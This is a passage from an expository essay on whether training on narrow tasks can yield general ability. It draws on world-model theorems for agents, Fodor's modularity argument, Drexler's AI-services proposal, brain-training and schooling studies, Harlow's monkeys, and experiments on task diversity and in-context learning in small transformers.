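The theorem from van Rooij and colleagues doesn't establish that narrow training must fail, though Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that it can succeed. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees with them. Good results on easy tests can also hide large differences between AI systems and people.

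### What a capable agent must know about its world

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without building an internal representation of the world. On this view, practice might produce a flexible agent with a huge stock of good reactions but no knowledge of how its surroundings work.

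*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have a world model. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can always see the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. When the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state with some fixed probability. A world model here is a set of estimates of those probabilities.

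The goals are instructions such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". Each step can require something to happen now, next or eventually, and an instruction can offer alternatives. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth n.

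Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can watch how such an agent responds to different goals can estimate every transition probability p, with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent bets. Imagine an unreliable coffee machine that produces a coffee 70% of the time when the agent presses the button. The agent will press it ten times, returning to the machine after each attempt. It can aim for at most r coffees or for more than r, and it has to show its choice with its first move, by turning left for "at most" or right for "more". The chances are:

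| r | At most r coffees | More than r coffees | A perfect agent turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

The agent switches from right to left between 6 and 7. From this, an observer who has never seen the coffee machine can work out that the machine succeeds between about 65% and 74% of the time. With a hundred presses, the range would shrink to 69.4–70.4%. The agent couldn't have made these choices reliably without information about the machine.

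An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two chances are close, which makes the switching point less exact. For the coffee machine, a goal depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1 give an error of at most about 0.10. Reducing this to 0.01 requires a depth of about 5,001. If the bound holds at that depth, even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 has an error of at most 0.03, so it still has to know a lot.

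However, agents can still know little about rare events. If the machine explodes once in a thousand presses, the bound at depth 51 allows an error of nearly 7 in a thousand, several times the true probability. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that only pursues immediate results needs no world model. It has to know which button is more likely to produce a coffee on the next press, but it doesn't need to know the probabilities.

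They tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on records of random movement. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The result is encouraging for narrow training in one respect, because the proof only requires the agent to be good at a small set of simple goals like the coffee bets. An agent with an accurate world model can, in principle, work out how to reach any goal in that environment. So an agent can't master certain sets of simple tasks without acquiring enough information for all the others. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could explain how training on a variety of tasks gives a system abilities that nobody trained it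 for.

The theorem describes what an agent must contain if it already succeeds at these goals. It doesn't show that training will produce such an agent, and a developer could train a system for years without reaching that level. Richens and colleagues see the theorem as implying a limit on AI, because learning to handle many long tasks in the real world must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world.

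The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. It applies to anything that gives the right responses, including a huge table of goals and actions like the ones that Legg and Hutter accept and Chollet rejects. An observer could extract a model of the environment from the table, but an agent that only looks up actions in it couldn't use that model for a goal that wasn't listed. The theorem covers only an environment that stays the same, so an agent that knows one coffee machine perfectly may have to start again with another.

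### When the agent cannot see everything

Real agents rarely see the whole state of the world, and many choose partly at random. In February 2026, Cifuentes, of Dovetail Research, extended the result to both cases in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The failure rate now has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets always does at least half as well as the best agent, and nothing about the coffee machine can be learned from its choices.

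Cifuentes also showed that much simpler bets are enough for agents that don't choose at random. An observer can ask the agent to bet on either getting a coffee several times in a row or failing several times in a row. If the agent's success rate is 70%, the probability of three coffees in a row is 0.34, of one failure 0.30, and of four coffees in a row 0.24. A perfect agent would therefore bet on three coffees over one failure, and on one failure over four coffees. The observer can infer from these two choices alone that the success rate is between 68% and 72%.

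Cifuentes points out that, under the extension to partial observation, even a completely blind agent, to which every state looks the same, must still contain a model of the world to do well. This is because the goals refer to the true states and there is no time limit. A blind agent can wander at random until it happens to press the button often enough, and it may never find out that it has won. It only has to think about its first move, when it chooses a bet, and for that it needs to know the probabilities.

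If the goals referred to what the agent observes, a blind agent could do perfectly well without knowing anything about the world. Cifuentes also thinks a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. Most useful work has deadlines and depends on what the worker can see, so the extension supports a claim about practical agents less strongly than its title suggests.

### Fodor's objection to specialist minds

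Knowledge is of little use to someone who doesn't realise it is relevant. A hobbyist's tropical fish might start dying because the water company has switched to a different disinfectant, a change it announced in a letter. The hobbyist may know everything about fish and have read the letter carefully, and still not connect it to the deaths.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that people's ability to make such connections showed that the mind can't consist entirely of specialists. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he described specialist systems called modules. A module is encapsulated, meaning that it uses its own restricted information and can't draw on everything else the person knows. Vision is his main example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in different directions look unequal, even after one has measured them with a ruler.

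Fodor argued that belief is different because anything a person knows may turn out to bear on anything else. A letter about the water supply can be evidence about fish, and botany might be evidence about astronomy if someone found the connection. How well a belief is supported also depends on how it fits with the person's other beliefs, such as whether it makes the whole set simpler. A module that has access to only part of what a person knows can't judge what bears on a belief or how well the belief is supported.

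Adding more modules doesn't obviously help. A module for fish and a module for household letters could each do its job perfectly, and the person could still miss the connection between the two. A further system that routes information between modules would have to identify what is relevant to what, which was the original problem. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor used this argument against psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who held that the mind is modular throughout.

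Human thinking does seem to range in this way. Van Rooij and colleagues give the example of a person who plays chess, wonders why the opponent has left the room in a rage, and later puts the scene in a novel. Drawing partly on Fodor's work, they say that this range is what makes human thinking so hard to reproduce on a computer.

Fodor saw a problem with general-purpose computers too. A person with a million beliefs has about 500 billion pairs of beliefs to check for connections, and many connections involve more than two. A computer that checked them all before every decision would never decide anything. Fodor thought nobody knew how minds avoid this, so the theory that the mind is a computer was in trouble.

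The philosopher Peter Carruthers defended the idea that the mind is modular, notably in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006). He thinks a module may be able to use any information, provided that it uses only a little on each occasion, so it needn't be cut off from a fixed body of information. A person choosing between two restaurants, for instance, might consider any facts, one at a time, and stop at the first that favours one of them.

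Modules can also pass their results to one another. Carruthers gives language a special role in this because a sentence can combine ideas from different modules. When people silently say a sentence to themselves, it becomes available to many modules at once, and each may add something. For example, the hobbyist might think "the water is different this month", and the module that deals with fish can then use that thought.

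Carruthers drew some support from experiments by Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke in the 1990s. They hid a toy in a rectangular room with one blue wall, then turned small children around until they lost their bearings. The children used the room's shape to search for the toy but ignored the colour of the wall. Adults could use both, but later work found that they had trouble doing so while repeating speech aloud, which suggested that language helps combine the two kinds of information. Other studies have since found that young children do use the coloured wall in a larger room, so the evidence that the mind needs language to combine them is weaker than it first appeared.

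Carruthers also objected that Fodor modeled everyday thinking on science. A scientific community can spend decades finding out that one field bears on another, but individuals have much less time and often miss connections, as the hobbyist did. This is a good reply to the claim that people weigh everything they know. It explains less well how they ever find the right connection, since a quick search has to start in a promising place.

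For AI, then, much depends on how information moves between the specialists. Fodor's objection applies directly to a product that sends questions about fish to one model and letters to another. But narrow exercises don't have to produce encapsulated modules. A single language model, even one trained on separate exercises, can draw on all the earlier text in its input when it processes a word, so it could connect the letter with the dying fish if both were there. Fodor's problem returns in another form when the relevant fact is stored in the model's weights and nothing in the input triggers its recall.

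### General capability from many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford, argued that a large collection of AI services could do everything people expect from a general AI agent, without any single service being such an agent. Similarly, people manage to build aeroplanes even though no single person knows how to make every part.

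A service here performs a limited kind of task, such as translating documents or designing bridges, with limited time and resources. A fixed collection of services could not handle a new kind of task, just as the town machine could not when the bakery opened. Drexler answers that services can also do the work of developing AI. Some can collect data, while others can propose designs for a new system, train it or test it for errors. Together they form a service that develops new services. When the bakery opens, someone asks for a baking service and the collection produces one.

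The argument assumes that services can carry out the tasks involved in AI development, and that the resulting development system can extend the collection of services to any task that people want done. If both are true, the collection as a whole is general even though each service, such as baking or translation, remains narrow. It could also keep improving, since better development services would help to build still better ones. Drexler argued that people could have the benefits of a general agent without building one, and thought this would be safer, but didn't claim that general agents were impossible.

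Van Rooij and colleagues reject any piecemeal approach to building human-like thinking. They argue that if developers could quickly model all the separate abilities, combining the models must be intractable, because otherwise the two steps together would be a fast method of the kind the Ingenia theorem rules out. The argument is valid, but because it relies on that theorem, it has the same gap about human behaviour.

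A more serious worry is that the generality may have moved into the service that builds the other systems, since a service that can produce a competent system for any task, however unfamiliar, looks a lot like a general learner. Drexler can reply that it is a group of services with separate jobs, like the departments of an engineering company. That describes the parts fairly, but it doesn't explain how the group handles a task unlike any it has done before, and the answer bears on whether narrow training can produce general ability. By Chollet's standard, it would also matter how much data each new service needed.

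It may also be cheaper to combine the abilities in one model, as NVIDIA did with its specialist teachers and single student. If skills in one field help with another, a combined model gets that benefit, while separate services must each learn the shared part or get it from a common model. But a company that only wants documents translated doesn't need a system that can also design bridges, so both arrangements could survive.

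The collection also needs someone to notice which service is missing. That is easy for the bakery, because people know what bread is and can judge a loaf. It is harder for the hobbyist with the dying fish, who might have one service for fish diseases and another for summarising letters, but would have to suspect the water before thinking to use them together. Drexler's services could include one that looks for unexpected connections, and a developer could train it on connections people have already found. But to reward it for finding new ones, the developer would need to tell real connections from coincidences, which in many fields takes months of experiments.

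## Experiments on people: does practice on narrow tasks raise general ability?

For more than a century, psychologists have tested the theory that practice at one thing makes a person better at thinking in general, and it has mostly failed. Many schools once relied on this theory to justify teaching Latin to pupils who would never use it, and parents who hope that chess will help with arithmetic believe something similar. People also rely on it when they compare minds with machines. If the theory is right, a program that learns nothing from chess except chess lacks something that people have.

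### The theory of shared elements

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had five people practise marking every word containing both an *e* and an *s* in pages of a book. Before and after this practice, the five also marked words containing other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and the letter A on a sheet of 500 capitals. They improved considerably at the exercise they practised, but only part of the gain carried over to the other exercises, and it was larger in speed than in accuracy.

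In another of these experiments, one person spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs. The time for a set of pages fell from 617 seconds to 431, and errors fell from 22 to 11. When the same person marked other parts of speech, the time fell by only 4% and errors rose from 15 to 50.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task improves another only where the two share identical elements. Accuracy improved most on words with *s* and *p* and words with *e* and *r*, which each shared a letter with the practice exercise. The shared element can also be an idea. In a related experiment, people practised judging the areas of rectangles and then improved less at judging other shapes. Some of the skill carried over because a person could judge a triangle to be about as big as a certain rectangle and remember that such a rectangle measured 49 square centimetres.

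These experiments were small, and Thorndike and Woodworth called them rough. To check how much people improve just by repeating a test, they tested eight people twice with no practice in between. These people needed 5% to 14% less time on the second attempt but made more errors, so some of the speed that seemed to carry over from practice probably came from repeating the test.

The theory is also a little too easy to defend, because nobody can list all the elements of a task in advance. A defender can explain any transfer afterwards by finding something the two tasks share. But the theory does make one testable prediction, that practice should help a lot with very similar tasks and hardly at all with very different ones.

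### Working memory, music and chess

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, as a shopper does when adding up prices. People with better working memory tend to do better on tests of fluid intelligence. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that people who practised a working-memory exercise improved on one of these tests. This suggested that a narrow exercise could strengthen an ability that nearly all thinking depends on, and a large brain-training industry now makes a similar promise.

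A common exercise is *n*-back. A square jumps around a grid, and the person presses a key whenever it lands where it was two jumps earlier. As the person improves, they have to match its position from three jumps earlier, then four.

People have also hoped that learning chess or music would raise general ability. Sala and Gobet (2017) report in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, equivalent to 7 or 8 IQ points. But this may only mean that clever people are more likely to take up chess and keep playing.

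To test whether training works, researchers compare a trained group with a control group, and what the control group does matters. Suppose fifty people practise *n*-back for a month while fifty others, a passive control group, do nothing. The trained group may try harder on the final test because they know the training is supposed to make them cleverer. An active control group spends the same time on a task that seems equally serious but lacks the feature under study, such as searching for shapes on a screen. If both groups then improve by the same amount, the researchers have no reason to credit *n*-back.

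The results depend heavily on the control group. In studies of children, music lessons appeared to improve other abilities by 0.25 standard deviations compared with passive groups, but by only 0.03 compared with active ones. For working-memory training, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. Sala and Gobet also found that this training improved performance on other memory tasks (near transfer) by 0.46 compared with passive groups and 0.44 compared with active ones, so expectations can't explain that gain.

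Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined 14 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) covering 332 samples and 21,968 people. Far transfer averaged 0.12 standard deviations, or about 1.8 IQ points. The average fell to 0.00 when they counted only the studies with active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results more often than negative ones.

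| Training | Far transfer, all studies | Far transfer, active control groups, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory (adults) | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Action video games (adults) | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Music (children) | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess (children) | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Video games with physical exercise (older adults) | 0.15 | −0.02 |

The corrected figure for chess comes from only three samples, so it is much less certain than the one for working memory. Comparing *n*-back with an active control can also miss a real effect if the control task, such as searching for shapes, also makes people slightly better at thinking in general. But then the choice of exercise would hardly matter, and the effect would still be small. A gain of 0.12 standard deviations would move an average person past only about five others in a group of a hundred.

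### The dispute among training researchers

Many people who study cognitive training are more hopeful. In 2019 C. Shawn Green and 47 other researchers published recommendations for better experiments and urged funding agencies to spend more on the field. They argued that "brain training" is too broad a category to judge because each kind of training will have its own effects. They also thought existing studies were difficult or impossible to compare, even in a meta-analysis, because their methods differed so much.

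Gobet and Sala, who criticize this article at length, reply that mixed results don't have to mean that some methods work and others don't. They borrow an example of 30 simulated studies of whether people who like their jobs are more committed to their employers. A computer generated all 30 results from a single true correlation of 0.33, using small samples, and labelled the organizations large or small at random. The resulting correlations range from −0.10 to 0.56, and 83% of the studies in "large" organizations found a significant link, compared with 50% of those in "small" ones. A reader who didn't know the labels were random could easily invent a theory about why size matters.

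Gobet and Sala checked whether the results on far transfer varied more than chance would explain, and found that they hardly did. This is good evidence against the claim that the average hides some successful methods among those tested, though it can't rule out a method that nobody has tried. They also argue against the suggestion that training helps only some people, because if it helped some and left the rest unchanged, the average would be above zero.

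Researchers also disagree about how much active control groups matter. Au and colleagues pooled earlier meta-analyses and found no meaningful difference between active and passive groups. Gobet and Sala object that this work combined near transfer, where expectations matter little, with far transfer, where they matter more. They add that it treated the meta-analyses as independent even though some included the same studies.

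### Large trials and long trials

Scientific American's *No gain from brain training* describes an online study of 11,430 volunteers aged 18 to 60. One group practised reasoning, planning and problem solving. Another practised the skills that commercial programs target, such as short-term memory, attention and mathematics. The control group used the internet to answer obscure questions. The volunteers improved at the tasks they practised, but no group improved on general tests of memory, reasoning and learning.

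*A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training* (Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer, 2019) examined the test scores of 60,222 people and found no advantage for those who said they did brain training. This is weaker evidence than a trial, since people who worry about their memory may be more likely to buy a brain-training program.

*Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* (Sutton, Catling and colleagues, 2025) tested whether older people might benefit more. It randomly assigned 103 healthy people aged 60 to 84 to use either a brain-training app called Peak or a collection of card and board games for about 15 minutes a day over three months. The Peak group improved on all the tasks they trained on, but did not improve more than the games group on anything else.

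They didn't even improve on the researchers' version of *n*-back, although Peak includes games that closely resemble it. This may be because near transfer needs more practice than they got. The app picked six of its 48 games each day, so each game came up only about once every eight days.

The same objection applies to most of this research. In a 2014 review cited by Sutton and colleagues, half of the training studies gave people at most 8 hours and 20 minutes of practice, and 90% gave them less than 20 hours. Chess masters practise for far longer, but much of their skill is recognizing tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces, which doesn't help them learn Chinese.

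### A year of school

School lasts longer than brain training and is more varied. A school year is perhaps a thousand hours, and a pupil may study fractions, a poem and the causes of a war in one morning. People who spend more years at school have higher IQs on average, but people with higher IQs also tend to stay at school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, gathered studies designed to separate the effect of schooling on IQ from this tendency. The studies included 42 data sets and 615,812 people, and used three methods.

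The first method relies on the cutoff date for starting school. Two children born a few weeks apart, on either side of the date, can differ by a year of schooling when they take the same test. Studies of this kind estimate that the extra year raises IQ by 5.2 points.

The second kind of study uses changes in the law. In the 1960s Norway added two years of compulsory schooling, but some districts made the change earlier than others. Researchers compared young men from different districts on the test they all took when they entered military service, and estimated a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year of schooling. The average across all studies of this kind was 2.1 points.

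In the third method, researchers test the same people before and after they complete their education, and check whether those who stayed longer did better than their earlier scores predicted. The estimated gain is about 1.2 IQ points for each extra year of education.

Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, point out that the first method measures the effect of starting school a year earlier, the second an extra year of compulsory school, and the third a year of higher education. Education therefore seems to add less at later stages, but the children in the cutoff studies were about 10 years old when tested, while the average ages in the other studies were 48 and 63. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no cutoff study that followed the children into adulthood, so part of the 5.2 points may disappear as they grow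 up.

Eriksson and colleagues also think that 1.2 points is too high for higher education. If two ten-year-olds both score 110 on a test, but one had a bad day and would normally score 115, that child is more likely to go to university and to do well on a later test. A researcher who knows only their childhood scores will attribute the difference in later scores to university. Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this in data on British people born in 1970, and for the limitations of the adult test, which had only 23 possible scores. They estimated a gain of 0.4 points a year.

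Genetic evidence also suggests that schooling raises IQ. Chance determines which of a parent's genetic variants a child inherits, and some variants are more common among people who stay at school longer. If people with those variants also have higher IQs, the extra schooling may be the cause. Anderson, Howe and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*, but 125 of their 148 schooling variants were more strongly linked to intelligence than to schooling. Using only the other 23, they still found an effect of about 2.4 IQ points for each year of school. They also found an effect of intelligence on schooling.

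### General ability or many separate skills

An IQ score combines the results of many short tests. School might raise it by making people better at thinking in general, or by teaching them many separate skills, such as defining words and doing sums. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell which, because most of the studies reported scores on particular tests. They found gains on tests of both fluid intelligence and knowledge. In the cutoff studies, the gain was 6.2 points on tests of material that schools teach directly and 3.8 points on other tests.

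Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) examined the question more directly in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, a study of 1,091 people born in 1936. Most had taken an intelligence test in Scotland at age 11, and at about 70 they all took ten different tests. Ritchie and colleagues compared three ways schooling might affect the later scores. It might raise the general factor, the single quantity that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different mental tests. It might improve performance on particular tests directly, or it might do both.

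The explanation with only direct effects fitted the data best. More schooling was associated with higher scores on seven of the ten tests, after allowing for intelligence at age 11. The other three tests all measured how much a person can hold in mind, for example by asking them to repeat a list of digits backwards. This is roughly the ability that *n*-back is supposed to train.

All three explanations fitted the data well, and in one alternative analysis the best of them had only a slight advantage over the one that combined both kinds of effect. The study also relied on natural differences in how long people stayed at school, so other differences between these people may have affected the results.

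The "specific skills" may also be broader than the phrase suggests, since the seven tests included finding patterns, arranging blocks and remembering stories. Someone who improves at all of these has gained much of what people ordinarily mean by being clever, whether or not a single underlying ability has changed. It is less clear why school would help with unfamiliar problems. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that knowledge gives people better strategies for solving them, and that years of demanding work may exercise memory and reasoning.

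The theory of shared elements can also explain the gains, since reading and arithmetic are part of a huge number of other tasks. This fits the claim that many narrow tasks together can produce broad ability. But school is both longer and more varied than brain training, and none of these studies compares varied lessons with the same number of hours of *n*-back.

### Monkeys that learned how to learn

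Thorndike and Woodworth tested whether practising one task made people better at another. They noted that it might instead make people improve faster when they later practised the second task, which their experiments would have missed.

In 1949, Harry Harlow published an experiment that tested this possibility in monkeys. In each problem, a monkey chose between the same two objects for several turns, and food was always under the same one. The monkey could only guess on the first turn, but a perfect learner would be right from the second turn on, by choosing the same object again if it had found food and switching if it had not.

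Harlow gave the monkeys 344 of these problems, with a new choice to learn each time. In the first eight problems, they chose correctly on the second turn 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. In the last 112, they chose correctly more than 90% of the time. Knowing where the food had been in an old problem was no use in a new one, so the monkeys must have learned something about how to solve such problems. Part of what they learned was to give up bad habits, such as always choosing the object on the left.

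*Learning set formation and conceptualization* (Thomas, 2012) quotes Harlow's description of this as "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters". Slow practice on hundreds of problems produced a fast learner, much as pretraining may produce a model capable of in-context learning. But the restriction to frequently encountered situations is important, because every problem had the same form and this was still near transfer. Baxter's theorem about learning from many tasks has a similar limit.

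Age also mattered. *Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning* (Harlow, Harlow and colleagues, 1960) tested monkeys between 60 and 360 days old. By about 150 days, they could learn their first problem as well as they ever would. Yet no age group matched adults at learning how to learn, and the youngest could hardly do it at all. The brain apparently has to mature before practice can have this effect.

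### Missing a useful analogy

Even when people have learned exactly what they need, they may not think of using it. Gick and Holyoak (1980) studied this in *Analogical Problem Solving*, using a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor wants to destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. Weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

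Some people first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress but can't send the whole army down one road. The general divides the army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. According to the textbook chapter *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, 10% of people solved the medical problem without help, and 30% solved it after reading the story. With a hint to use the story, 75% to 92% solved it.

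So most people could apply the general's plan to the tumour but didn't think of it. Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that if a hint improves performance, retrieving the relevant memory must be an important step that people find difficult on their own. Subject matter also makes a difference. In one of the experiments, people had to solve the general's problem themselves, and 49% found the equivalent solution, according to a summary by Davies (2003). That is about five times the proportion who solved the medical problem unaided, although the two problems have the same structure.

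Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) suggest that people who study several examples can form a general rule, which is easier to apply to a new problem than any of the examples. Someone who has read about the general attacking a fortress and about firefighters surrounding a blaze with small hoses might forget the details of the stories but remember the rule "use many weak forces from different directions".

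The order of events matters too. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people clues after they had tried and failed to solve a problem, and some noticed the connection without a hint. The hobbyist with the dying fish would probably have a better chance of suspecting the water if the company's letter arrived after the fish fell ill. Fodor was right that people can connect distant pieces of knowledge, but these experiments suggest they often fail to, even when they learned one piece a few minutes earlier.

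### What people bring to the experiments

A language model that gets better only at chess puzzles has done roughly what people do after practising *n*-back. The absence of far transfer after narrow practice therefore doesn't distinguish models from people. Showing that a model lacks human flexibility requires other evidence, such as its failure on unfamiliar problems or the amount of practice it needs to learn something new.

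These studies also don't show that narrow practice can never produce general ability. Everyone in the brain-training studies could already talk, reason and follow instructions, and even the children in the schooling studies had at least six years of experience before the lessons that the researchers measured. Eight hours of *n*-back adds very little to a lifetime of other activity, so a lack of improvement is almost no evidence of how people became intelligent. Such practice is more like giving a finished model a little extra training than like pretraining, which starts from random weights.

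To find out how general ability forms, researchers would need to control what a learner practises from the beginning. They can't do this with children, but they can train one small neural network on a single puzzle and another on a thousand different ones.

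## Experiments on small models: when many narrow tasks produce a general method

Small neural networks need so little compute that researchers can train hundreds of them from random weights for a single experiment. Because they also invent the tasks, researchers can work out in advance which methods would solve each task, then check which method a network has learned.

### From 32 tasks to 32,000

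Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on a problem called linear regression. Each task is like a shop that sells eight goods at prices it doesn't display. The model sees a basket and its bill, then another basket and its bill, and has to predict each bill from the ones before it. The bills contain small random errors. (In the real experiment the goods are only numbers, and prices and amounts can be negative.)

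The experiment has four steps:

1. Before training, a computer creates a fixed set of shops by choosing their prices at random.
2. For each exercise, it picks one of these shops, makes up 16 new baskets and works out the bills.
3. The model predicts the bills in turn, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce the squared errors.
4. After training, the weights stay fixed. The researchers test the model on new baskets from the old shops, and on new shops whose prices come from the same random source.

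Nobody tells the model which shop a basket comes from. In the main comparison, every model trained on 128 million of these exercises, which works out to 4 million per shop with 32 shops and about 3,900 per shop with 32,768.

Raventós and colleagues compared the models with two ideal methods. The memorizing predictor assumes that every shop is one of those in the training set. It gives each known shop a weight proportional to exp(−*S* ÷ 2σ²), where *S* is the sum of the squared errors that the shop's prices would have made on the bills so far, and σ² is the variance of the random errors. It then averages the known prices using these weights. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, assumes only that the prices come from the general random source. With a single good, its estimate is:

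price = sum of (amount × bill) ÷ (sum of amount² + σ²)

Suppose σ² is 0.25, as in the experiment, and a market has two flour stalls, one charging £1 a kilo and the other £2. A new stall opens and charges £1.60 a kilo. Someone pays £3.20 there for 2 kilos, and each method has to predict the bill for 3 kilos, which should be £4.80.

The memorizing predictor uses only the prices £1 and £2. A price of £1 would have been wrong by £1.20 and a price of £2 by 80p, so it gives them weights of 17% and 83%. Their weighted average is £1.83, so it predicts £5.50. Ridge regression doesn't use the old stalls' prices. It estimates a price of (2 × 3.20) ÷ (4 + 0.25), or £1.51, and predicts £4.52.

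| | After one purchase | After ten identical purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing predictor | £5.50 | £6.00 |
| Ridge regression | £4.52 | £4.77 |
| Correct bill | £4.80 | £4.80 |

The memorizing predictor gets worse here with more evidence, because the probability it assigns to a price of £2 approaches 100%. At the two old stalls, though, no method can do better on average than memorizing. Training rewards only accuracy on the old tasks, so we would expect more training to bring a model closer to memorizing.

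When trained on 32 tasks, the model did very well on those tasks but failed on new ones in the same way as the memorizing predictor. With 1,024 tasks, it did better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks but not as well as ridge regression. With 32,768, it matched ridge regression even on tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks, far from any it had been trained on.

The effect of extra training also depended on the number of tasks. With up to 16,384 tasks, more exercises from the same tasks made the model less like ridge regression, but with 32,768 or more they made it more like ridge regression, even though memorizing the tasks would still have given a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues call this switching point the task diversity threshold. They also checked whether the model was just memorizing a blurred version of each task, and found that it did better on new tasks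 than the best predictor that works that way.

So practice on a fixed set of narrow tasks can produce a method that works outside the set, even when the training doesn't reward this. Like Harlow's monkeys, the trained model learns quickly, and it can work out a new shop's prices from only a few bills.

The threshold also roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of goods, from 8 to 16 and then to 32. This is slow growth, because the number of possible shops grows exponentially with the number of goods. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, so a larger network may need more variety before it stops memorizing. Beyond a certain size, though, making the network wider did not change the threshold.

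### Similar tasks are less useful

The prices in this experiment's new shops came from the same random source as those in the old ones, as Baxter's theorem about learning from many tasks requires. Goddard, Smith and colleagues tested what happens when the new tasks come from a different source, in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025).

They treated the numbers that define a task as a direction. With three numbers, each direction is a point on a globe. They trained models on tasks from a region around the north pole and tested them on tasks from the whole globe. When the region extended less than about 120° from the pole, which is a latitude of 30° south, the models did well only on tasks inside it. When the region was larger, the models did about equally well everywhere. Random errors in the data raised this threshold to about 135°.

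These models were trained on a large share of the possible tasks. A region of 120° covers three quarters of a globe, and with the ten numbers used in the main experiment it covers about 94% of all directions. Still, the tasks near the south pole were at least 55° away from any training task, so the models must have learned more than how to fill small gaps between training tasks.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models to compare the effects of the number of tasks and their similarity. Models trained on few tasks often failed even on new tasks from inside the training region. Models trained on many similar tasks handled new tasks inside the region but not outside it, and only those trained on many varied tasks did well in both. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, 2026) supports this with a proof for a simplified transformer, where variety is measured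 by how little the sets of tasks overlap. More variety in this sense also shortens the long period early in training when the model makes no progress.

However, models trained on a small region of tasks beat least squares, a standard general method, when they had only a few examples of a new task from that region.

### When memorizing wins later

A model can also learn a general method and then lose it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) found this in three kinds of task. In one, a model sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next. The general method counts the colours so far, while a memorizing predictor works out which of the training urns the balls probably came from. With a moderate number of training urns, models first behaved like the general method and later like the memorizing predictor.

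Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity:

log odds of memorizing = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the amount of training. ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the general method's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing predictor and the general method, defined as shortest program length, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. The researchers estimated them by running file-compression software on each method's code and data. They fitted the other three numbers, α, β and γ, to the models' behaviour.

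Early in training, N is small and the simpler method dominates. As N grows, the memorizing predictor's greater accuracy on the training tasks counts for more. Adding tasks lengthens the memorizing program, which has to store them all, but not the program for counting colours. If α were 0.5 and the complexity gap doubled, memorizing would take four times as long to overtake the simpler method. With only three fitted numbers, the formula predicted the models' behaviour very closely.

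Raventós and colleagues thought that above the threshold, more training only brings a model closer to the general method. Wurgaft and colleagues disagree. They found that such models get closer to both methods, but approach memorizing faster. They suspect that with enough training, memorizing would always replace the general method. But their models trained on the most varied tasks were still using the general method when training stopped, and they accept that the switch could take infinitely long if the two methods make nearly the same predictions.

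Different simplified models give different results, so theory doesn't settle the matter. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), the general method appears first and is later replaced by a specialized one, though it lasts longer when the tasks are more varied. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rises during training if there are few training tasks, but falls steadily if there are many.

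Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside the networks to find out how this happens. Their tasks are Markov chains, processes that move between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each chain is like a visitor wandering through a museum with ten rooms, and each visitor has their own habits about where to go next. The model sees one visitor's route and has to predict the next room.

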